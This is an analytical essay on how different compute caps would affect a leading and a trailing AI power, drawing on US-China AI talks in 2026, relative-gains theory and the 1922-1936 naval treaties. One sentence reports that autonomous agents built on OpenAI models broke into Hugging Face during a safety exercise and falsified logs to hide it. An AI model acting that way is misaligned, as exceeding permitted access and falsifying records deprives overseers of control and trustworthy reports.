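# Why a Trailing AI Power Resists Compute Caps That Preserve Its Disadvantage

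## Compute, caps and the two powers

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, and the United States has far more of them in use than China does. Some researchers and politicians want a compute cap, an agreed limit on how much computing power may go into AI. They think developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it, and that neither country will slow down unless the other does too.

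If two states freeze their compute at current levels, the leader stays ahead and the trailing state gives up its chance of catching up. Arms control negotiators know this problem well. China trails the United States, so it would be the one giving up that chance.

### What compute is and where it goes

AI chips multiply numbers and add up the results very quickly. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

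A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them from data. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the current parameters, measures the error, and then works backwards to find which way to nudge every parameter so that the error shrinks. Predicting costs about two FLOP per parameter per token, and working backwards costs about four. So, roughly,

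FLOP for the run ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers have since trained frontier models, the most capable of their day, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over three hundred times as much. The formula leaves out a later stage that now takes substantial compute, in which developers train the model further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

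An Nvidia H100, a chip that American labs bought in bulk from 2023, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. In a large cluster, each chip averages perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip about 8,000 years and 100,000 chips about a month.

Companies pay for larger training runs because the return is unusually predictable. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law, as compute, data and parameters grow together. Under a power law, each equal proportional cut in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so a developer who wants steady progress from scale alone has to keep multiplying the size of the run.

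The big training run is only one use of compute, and often not the largest. Researchers first test their ideas in many smaller runs, most of which yield nothing useful. Once the model is finished, answering its users also takes compute, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a chat reply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research share went into the final training runs of models it released. The proportions will have changed since then. Largely the same chips can do all this work, so a country with more of them can try more ideas and serve more customers as well as train larger models.

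### What a cap would limit

A cap could apply to a single training run, to a country's total stock of chips, or to the rate at which that stock grows. No such cap binds either country. Some laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers must assess risks and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" once the compute used to train a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. Developers that meet these duties may train models as large as they can afford.

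American export controls restrict only China's compute. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor Chinese buyers can get under approved licences, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they are ordering few of them while China builds its own chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access lets a Chinese company rent computing time abroad on hardware it cannot buy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new restriction. Any American proposal for a mutual cap would therefore come from a government that already restricts China's supply.

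The first of two arguments for a cap is that people could lose control of the technology. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of humanity losing control to systems far more capable than itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, reposted the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. An earlier VOA report described an incident of the kind that feeds this worry, in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Ansari did not specifically ask for a compute cap, but a cap is one way to enforce a pause or a slower pace.

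Compute is also easier to inspect than research. Chips are physical objects, only a handful of firms can make the best ones, and the data centres that house them can draw as much electricity as a city. An inspector could in principle count the chips, but could not see from outside what a research team has learned.

### Equal in form, unequal in effect

Suppose the leading power, meaning the state with more of whatever an agreement limits, has ten units of compute, and the trailing power has one. They sign a treaty under which neither may add any. The treaty treats them identically, since each gives up the right to build, but twenty years later they still have ten and one. Before the treaty, the trailing power could hope to reverse its disadvantage by investing, but now it is legally obliged to stay behind.

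The trailing power could insist on parity, meaning equal limits on whatever the agreement counts. But a common limit at ten would hold the leading power at its current level while its rival grew tenfold, and a common limit at one would make it scrap nine-tenths of what it has. Either limit would be hard to defend at home, and American opposition to limits on AI comes partly from a wish to keep the lead. Chinese objections to this general kind of limit go back to the 1963 nuclear test ban.

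The same reasoning applies to nuclear diplomacy now. New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and President Donald Trump wants a successor that includes China. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, notes that China has less motivation to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A deal that preserved the current proportions would leave each of them with about eight times as many warheads as China.

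The United States has roughly five to ten times as much AI compute as China, though estimates vary with how they count smuggled chips, rented capacity abroad and China's own production. The gap between the two countries' best models is much narrower. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put top Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October 2026, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmark percentages are a crude measure, and a few points at the top of a test can hide a large difference in what a model can do. Still, they help explain why Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

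### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about limiting its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry calls it the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, so for now the officials who negotiate tariffs are also handling the AI talks.

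Xi Jinping then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) briefly reported both agreements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House gave much the same account but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in keeping with Trump's preference for "SI" over "AI".

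The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, but even there most of the work remains. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The investor Stephen Wu asked, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, whether the text defines an incident at all (a stolen model? a market crash?) and who sits at each end of the line. If agents like the Hugging Face ones got into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the line to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The line would not affect how large the model behind the agents could be.

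Chinese expectations for the November round were similar. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side and listed three subjects in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: shared grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in a wider framework where more countries have a voice. The list includes no cap on training or chips. The third subject matches Beijing's official position. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that talks with Washington are one path among others.

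Bessent described the American position on 10 November in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reprinted the main passages. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, and that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would be sharing methods while both intended to keep competing. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

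The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said that the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching. He called minimal safeguards a good thing that both men favoured. When a reporter asked what these would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

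The most specific result came out a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent had told CNBC the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, VOA noted, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance. Even if fully honoured, the agreement would govern only who authorises an operation, so either army could still multiply its compute every year.

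It is unclear whether the standing dialogue has held its November session, since no public report of a meeting or its decisions had surfaced by 3 December. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the session and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

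Few specialists expected Washington and Beijing to agree to limits on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such a negotiation needs. Trump and Xi were then days away from a fourth meeting in 2026. Before the meeting, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the US was not trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He added that Washington would still insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

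## What each kind of cap does to an existing gap

Suppose the leading power has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10. These numbers are illustrative, though ten to one is at the upper end of estimates for the United States and China. A unit is a fixed amount of computing speed, so a state with ten times the units can do ten times the work in the same time.

The gap is 10 to 1 as a ratio and 90 units as a difference. A treaty can hold one constant while the other changes, so it matters which one a government quotes. The table shows both under four caps, along with the largest training run each side could do if it used all its compute on one model.

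| | Leading power | Trailing power | Ratio | Difference | Largest run, each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today, no treaty | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 | 100 and 10 |
| Freeze in place | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 | 100 and 10 |
| Each may double yearly, after two years | 400 | 40 | 10 to 1 | 360 | 400 and 40 |
| Each cuts by half | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | 45 | 50 and 5 |
| No run above 5 units | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 | 5 and 5 |

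### A freeze in place

A freeze saves both sides the money they would have spent on building, but it also takes away the trailing power's chance to catch up. How much that matters depends on what would have happened without the treaty. If the trailing power has 10 units of compute, its rival has 100, and both would have doubled every year, the freeze prevents the gap from growing from 90 units to 360 in two years. If the trailing power would have tripled its compute every year while its rival's grew by half, it would have had 90 units against 225 after two years, and the freeze holds it at a 10-to-1 disadvantage instead of 2.5 to 1. A government that trusts its own chip industry therefore has more reason to refuse a freeze than one that expects to fall further behind.

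The leading power can use its 100 units however it chooses, so it could match the trailing power's largest possible training run with 10 of them and still have 90 left for experiments, customers and the armed forces.

A freeze must also define what stays frozen. If the treaty counts chips instead of computing speed, each side may swap old chips for faster ones. Suppose the leading power has 100 chips and the trailing power has 10, all equally fast. The leader replaces its chips with ones twice as fast, but the trailing power is cut off from the best suppliers and can only get chips as fast as its old ones. The leader's advantage in computing speed then doubles from 10:1 to 20:1.

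A freeze also requires an accurate count of each side's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's records of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, without adjusting for quality. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, nearly as many as Epoch attributed to China. Hidden chips matter more on the smaller side. In the example, 5 undeclared units would add 5 per cent to the leading power's total and 50 per cent to the trailing power's, so the leading power has good reason to demand inspections before it signs a freeze.

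### Equal growth and equal cuts

Unlike a freeze, an equal growth limit lets the trailing power keep building, but it also lets the absolute gap widen. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing power has 10, and both double their compute every year, the most the limit allows. The ratio stays at 10 to 1, but the difference grows from 90 units to 180 after one year and 360 after two.

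If a treaty lets each side at most double its compute each year, the trailing power gives up the advantage of starting small. Suppose the leading power starts with 100 units and the trailing power with 10. In the first year the leading power may buy another 100 units, but the trailing power may not, because that would multiply its total by eleven. After two years the leading power could match everything its rival has and still have 360 units left for running experiments and serving customers, on a scale that neither side could manage at the start.

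If the cap were instead worded so that each side may add 10 units a year, it would still be an equal growth limit, but the leading power's relative advantage would shrink. After two years the totals would be 120 and 30, a ratio of 4 to 1, and after ten years they would be 200 and 110. The difference stays at 90 units, but because the ratio falls, the leading power would be the one to object.

A 50 percent cut for both powers takes the leading power from 100 units to 50 and the trailing power from 10 to 5. The leading power has to switch off ten times as much compute, which its newspapers will emphasize. The gap falls by half, from 90 units to 45, so a trailing power that worries about the absolute gap gains something.

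But the same proportional cut causes a longer delay for the power with less compute. Before the cut, a training run that would keep one unit busy for 60 months would take the leading power 18 days using all its compute, and the trailing power six months. The cut doubles these times to 36 days and a year, delaying the leading power by 18 days and the trailing power by six months. The trailing power would also have no compute left to serve its users during the run.

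A proportional cut is unfair when measured by time, but roughly fair when measured by the quality of the largest model each side can train in a given time. Prediction error follows a power law in compute, so halving compute raises the error by about the same factor at 100 units as at 10. If the treaty instead made each side scrap 5 units, it would leave 95 against 5, or 19 to 1, and no trailing power would sign.

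Fearon (1998) observed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that there are always many ways to write an arms, trade or environmental treaty, and that states have to bargain over which version to adopt before they can enforce any of them. A cap that lets compute double each year and a cap that lets it grow by 10 units each year are two such versions.

### A limit on each training run

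The fourth cap limits each training run to 5 units of compute but doesn't limit total compute. The leading power can do 20 runs of that size at once, and the trailing power can do 2.

Both sides may now put at most 5 units into one model. Without the cap, the leading power could have used 100 and the trailing power 10, so the leader gives up 95% of its largest run and the trailing power gives up half. The largest runs on the two sides are now equal, which none of the other three caps achieves.

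The leading power's advantage in spare compute, however, is larger than the overall ratio suggests. If each side keeps one permitted run going, the leading power has 95 units left and the trailing power has 5, a ratio of 19 to 1. The leading power could start 19 more full-sized runs, each testing a different method, and keep whichever worked best. Its researchers would still have what they learned after the cap ended. If one unit can serve 10 million users, the leading power's spare compute could also serve 950 million people, and the trailing power's could serve 50 million.

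Armies need compute to train models and also to run them, for example to search satellite images or plan operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A state with 19 times the spare compute could run many more such systems at once, even under a limit on training.

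A cap on the size of a run can limit either total arithmetic, in FLOP, or computing speed, in FLOP per second. A cap on the total lets the leading power finish sooner. Suppose the cap equals the work 5 units do in three months. If the chips worked together perfectly, the leading power could finish in about four and a half days using all 100 of its units, while the trailing power would need 45 days with its 10. A cap on speed takes that advantage away.

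Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. One sets its strict cap on a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and the other two at 10²⁷. At the rates given earlier for an Nvidia H100, about 1,000 chips would reach the lowest cap in a month, and about a million would reach the highest. Depending on its level, a cap could therefore bind almost anyone with a data centre or only the largest builders in the world. In the example, a cap of 50 units would bind only the leading power and leave the trailing power room to grow.

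The two proposals with the highest limit also cap speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other at 10²⁰. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 116 days at the faster speed and more than three years at the slower one. The proposal with the lowest limit adds a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the training a model gets after the main run. Without such a cap, a leading power could use its spare compute to improve models it had already trained.

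The trailing power would also need to know that its rival was not secretly combining those units. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, partly by re-running some of the declared work, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In the example, to rule out a secret run of more than 5 units, inspectors would have to account for at least 95 of the leading power's 100 units, but only 5 of the trailing power's 10.

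Spreading a run across many sites makes this harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites. One remedy they favour is slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside, which could carry answers to users but not the constant updates that a large training run needs. The leading power could then keep serving customers with its surplus but could not use it for large training runs.

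That works only for chips the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tries to conceal a data centre, nobody can rule out a hidden one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the top of that range, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, which is ten times the limit in one of the proposals and a hundred times the limit in another.

### Absolute and relative gains

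Any of the four caps could leave both countries better off than no treaty if it made them less likely to lose control of a powerful system. A state's absolute gain is its benefit compared with having no treaty, and its relative gain is how that benefit compares with the other state's.

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued about which of these governments care about. Neoliberal institutionalists, among them Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, held that a state looks mainly at its own payoff, and that states can cooperate for mutual benefit even though no world government enforces their promises. If two states deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating next time. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, which neither side shoots down because the other would do the same.

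Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied for the realists, who think that the lack of a world government shapes nearly everything states do. Grieco argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood what this lack does to cooperation. Cheating is one danger. Another is that a partner keeps its word, gains more from the deal, and later uses the extra strength against you. Grieco put this in a formula:

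U = V − k(W − V)

A deal's net value to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. Suppose a freeze is worth 4 to the trailing power, in safety and money saved, and 10 to the leading power, which also gets a guaranteed lead. If k is 0.5, U for the trailing power is 4 − 3 = 1, and it signs. If k is 1, U is 4 − 6 = −2, and it refuses, even though the treaty would have made it safer.

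The formula does not explain where k comes from. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the situation states are in can produce this concern even if they have no taste for being ahead. The states in Powell's model care only about their own well-being, but one may be able to attack the other, and gains from cooperation can be turned into military strength. When the losses from fighting are low enough to make it a real option, an unequal gain is dangerous and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation becomes possible again when those losses are too high for anyone to consider fighting, because the same unequal gain then does little harm.

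The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to care about gaps. Duncan Snidal defended his result that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. That result does little to reduce the concern over compute, where the United States and China are by far the most important parties.

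Powell's answer seems more useful here because it shifts the question from Chinese attitudes to force. All-out war between two nuclear powers would be ruinous, which ought to make Beijing less worried about Washington's share. But Fearon (2018) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arms also affect how states settle disputes without fighting. China might never go to war over Taiwan and still get worse terms because it had a tenth of the compute. Nobody knows how much military strength a given amount of compute provides, and a government that guesses high will resist a freeze more strongly.

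A trailing power might also refuse a freeze because it is holding out for a better deal. This motive is hard to tell apart from fear, but the two call for different offers. A government that is only bargaining might accept a 10 to 1 ratio in exchange for money or access to foreign technology. One that fears force would want the ratio to change, or some guarantee about how the leading power uses its surplus.

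Leading powers make the same calculation. Tucker (1991), in *Partners and Rivals*, modelled joint work on advanced technology and assumed that the stronger partner weighs its own benefit against any loss of position relative to the weaker one. Bessent said in November that American labs need to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On that view, a cap that makes the largest runs equal has a serious drawback for Washington even if it makes everyone safer.

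The trailing power has the most reason to resist the freeze and the yearly doubling, since both lock in its disadvantage and the doubling adds to its rival's surplus every year. It has the most reason to welcome the 10-unit yearly allowance and, if inspectors can check it, the limit on each training run. Percentage cuts fall in between. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will reject any deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. How much pressure that would take depends on which cap Washington proposes.

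## Fixed ratios in the naval treaties, 1922–1936

Japan once accepted the kind of permanent inferiority that Salib expects China to refuse. In February 1922 it signed a treaty that limited its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American one, and twelve years later it gave notice that it would withdraw.

### What Japan signed

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but by its end they were competing to build warships, mainly capital ships (the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns). The United States had the money to win. Its 1916 building programme would have given it the strongest battle fleet in the world by the mid-1920s, while Japan was in a recession and could not afford the sixteen modern capital ships its navy wanted.

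In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships, scrap some, and hold their navies at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6. The resulting *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the two leading powers could each have fifteen ships of the largest size and Japan nine. With few exceptions, the five powers could build only to replace old ships, which in effect froze their capital fleets at a fixed ratio.

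Some analysts think the treaty only recorded what tight budgets would have produced anyway. John Maurer disagrees in Goldstein and Maurer's essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). He points out that most participants expected a managed build-up, and that President Warren Harding had privately told a journalist the United States would race if the others refused limits. If Maurer is right, Japan had to choose between accepting a fixed gap and falling further behind.

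Japan's naval staff still wanted 70 per cent. Sadao Asada, who used the Japanese navy's records for his chapter in the same collection, explains why the difference between 60 and 70 mattered. In 1920 Tokyo obtained a secret American war plan. From this and other intelligence, its officers concluded that the US Navy needed at least a three-to-two advantage to cross the Pacific and cut off Japan's sea trade. The American advantage would be 1.43 to 1 if Japan had 70 per cent of the American fleet, just under that threshold, but 1.67 to 1 if it had 60 per cent, enough for the plan to work. American admirals insisted on 60 for the same reason.

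Hughes could also read decoded Japanese telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran a small secret bureau in New York that broke foreign codes for the State and War Departments. According to the National Security Agency's history *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, on 2 December his staff decoded a telegram, sent from Tokyo four days earlier, that authorised the Japanese delegation, if pressed, to accept 5-5-3, the same 60 per cent ratio. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

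Hughes knew from the intercept that he could hold out, but he still had to make a concession. The three powers promised to leave their fortifications and naval bases unchanged across much of the Pacific, though not in Hawaii or Singapore. This ruled out an American fortress in Guam or the Philippines. Maurer concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, because an American fleet without a defended base nearby could not use its full strength there early in a war. The concession was a small one for Hughes. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he believed, rightly, that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime.

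### The two Katos

The Japanese delegation's two leading admirals were both called Kato but were unrelated. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, headed the delegation. He had designed the sixteen-ship programme, but in 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He thought a country's peacetime navy should match its industrial strength, and that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. Asada shows that he decided almost at once to accept Hughes's offer in exchange for the limits on bases.

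Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, drew the opposite conclusion from the same American wealth. He argued that the United States could be safe with a modest peacetime fleet because its factories could switch to building warships once a war began. Japan's could not, so it needed a large fleet from the start. He also argued that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so even 70 per cent was a concession, and that the Americans were dictating an unequal treaty. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, someone saw him in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

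Kato Tomosaburo overruled him, but died in August 1923. By then the navy and army staffs had rewritten Japan's defence policy to name the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy. The treaty also led to cuts at the naval academy, where the entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the year before. Three of the young officers in the plot that killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932 came from the classes affected by these cuts.

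The Japanese navy concentrated on ships whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. It planned large submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific, and heavy cruisers with the biggest guns the treaty allowed on anything smaller than a capital ship. It also tried to make up for its smaller numbers with skill. In August 1927, four cruisers collided during one of the night exercises Kato Kanji had ordered, causing 120 casualties.

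### London, 1930

At a conference in London in 1930, the three powers extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which they called auxiliary ships. An attempt in Geneva in 1927 had failed, mostly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. The Japanese navy went to London with three demands, and the table shows what it got.

| | Japanese navy's demand | Treaty of 1930 |
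| --- | --- | --- |
| All auxiliary ships | 70 per cent of the American total | 69.75 per cent |
| Heavy cruisers | 70 per cent | 60 per cent, but slightly over 70 in practice until 1936 |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

The cruiser figure was a compromise. Japan formally accepted a ratio of 60 per cent, but the United States promised not to finish three of its heavy cruisers while the treaty lasted, which kept Japan's actual ratio higher.

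Japan won full parity in submarines, but its naval staff was furious because the ceiling was a third below its target. Japan wanted submarines to patrol as far as Hawaii, help capture the Philippines and attack the American battle fleet, rather than to fight other submarines, so the number it needed did not depend on how many the Americans had. A higher ceiling would therefore have hurt Japan less, even if it had allowed the Americans more submarines than Japan.

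Wakatsuki Reijiro, the civilian who led the delegation, thought he had obtained the substance of all three demands. He also feared that a breakdown in the talks would start an arms race Japan could not afford. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the offer to a pie crust with no filling. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, encouraged by Emperor Hirohito, accepted it over the staff's objections, and the delegates signed on 22 April.

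The signing turned a dispute about cruisers into one about who governed Japan. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how Kato Kanji tried to appeal directly to the Emperor to block the treaty. The navy then claimed that the government had violated the Emperor's prerogative of supreme command. In November a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound. In the following years Osumi Mineo, an opponent of naval limits who became navy minister, forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties. Although Japan had secured nearly the 70 per cent it wanted, the people who had negotiated the treaty lost their influence.

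### The common upper limit

The powers had agreed to meet again in 1935, and preliminary talks began in London in October 1934. Japan sent Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who had fought the 1930 compromise as a member of its delegation. He told reporters that his government wanted to replace ratios with "global tonnage", a single total for each navy, because all the countries concerned should have equal rights. According to Papers Past's *Naval Parleys*, this principle was to apply regardless of the length of a country's coastline or sea routes. Every country would have the same upper limit and could choose its own mix of ships within it.

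Britain and the United States objected to equal limits because they had more ocean to defend. If all three navies could have 100 ships and the United States kept half of its fleet in the Atlantic, it would have 50 in the Pacific against Japan's 100. Britain, with an empire spread over several oceans, would have had to spread its fleet even more thinly. Equal limits would therefore have given Japan the strongest navy in its own region, where the ban on new bases already favoured it.

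Tokyo tried to soften its demand for equality. According to a U.S. State Department record of the talks, the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, suggested that Japan would never build up to the common limit if the others agreed to one. This would have given Japan formal equality and left the Americans and British with larger fleets, but only while Tokyo kept a promise that its next government could drop without breaking the treaty. The Taranaki Daily News' *Worth Continuing* (1934) reported that the Japanese delegation denied rumours that it might accept a milder ratio of 5-4-4 and said it opposed ratios in any form. Norman Davis, the American negotiator, refused to concede equality.

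In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Treaty. It walked out of a final conference in London in January 1936. The remaining powers agreed to limit the size and guns of individual ships but set no ratio between the fleets, and the Washington Treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan then began building the *Yamato* class in secret. These battleships were the most powerful in the world when they entered service, and they far exceeded the old 35,000-ton limit.

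### Why the ratio failed

Resentment of the ratio itself probably explains much of the Japanese navy's opposition to the treaties, but a slightly higher ratio would not have ended it. Saito Makoto, an admiral who became prime minister, said in 1933 that the turmoil in the navy went back to Kato Kanji's hostility to what Kato Tomosaburo had accepted in Washington, and Asada largely agrees. Yet the 1930 treaty came within a quarter of a percentage point of the overall figure that the navy had called essential, and the revolt followed anyway. By then Kato Kanji had decided that even 70 per cent was too little. Not everyone in the navy shared his view. In 1928 a committee of mostly moderate officers reported that the 1922 treaty was on the whole good for Japan because it also limited two much richer rivals.

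Japan's conflict with the United States over China explains more of the timing. Japan's 1923 defence policy predicted war between the two countries over their conflicting interests there, and in 1928 the dissenters on that committee repeated the argument. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, and in 1933 Japan left the League of Nations, which had condemned the conquest. The Japanese navy might have to keep the Americans out of a war in China, so it could not accept a ratio chosen to let the American fleet cross the Pacific.

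Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that comes with a settlement of political conflicts from arms control that deals only with weapons. The 1922 limits came with agreements on China and the Pacific. The 1930 London treaty dealt with ships, and after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the political agreements meant little.

The last explanation is that the United States was at fault for not building the fleet it was allowed. By Kato Kanji's figures, Japan in 1930 already had 74 per cent of American strength in auxiliary ships and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. Congress did not vote to build up to the treaty limits until March 1934. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May cites political scientists, including Robert Gordon Kaufman, who wrote a 1990 book on American naval limitation. They warn from this case that a democracy should not sign limits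 that its public will not support for long, and should not assume that public opinion restrains the other side as well.

America's neglect of its fleet made Japan's departure more dangerous, but it does little to explain why Japan wanted to leave. In 1925 the US Navy sent 56 ships, including twelve battleships, on a cruise to Australia and New Zealand, which Kato Kanji's circle took as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan. A bigger American fleet might have deterred them, but it would also have strengthened their argument for leaving. Most likely, the ratio created a grievance, and the conquest of Manchuria brought to power people who could act on it.

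### From ships to chips

Battleships were easier to limit by treaty than AI chips are. Each navy had a few dozen at most, they took years to build, and a foreign attaché could see them in harbour, so a government that broke the rules would probably have been found out before its new ships could fight. AI chips number in the millions, a large data centre can go up in a year or two, and the chip tracing described earlier may leave a million unaccounted for. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that cites the Washington Treaty as a reason to sign no limits on AI, says in *AI Dialogue with China* that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is a fair objection to counting a model's abilities, but computing speed is a reasonable measure of hardware, and finding all the hardware is harder than measuring it.

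Chips would also need replacing much sooner than battleships, which the 1922 treaty treated as good for twenty years. Chips fall behind newer designs within a few years, so a compute ratio would need replacement rules almost immediately, and each round of replacement would reopen the argument.

Naval officers on both sides fought hard over ten percentage points because they shared a theory of how much advantage an attacker needed. Nobody has a theory like that for compute, so a government might care less about the exact number, but it could not tell its generals that any particular number was safe.

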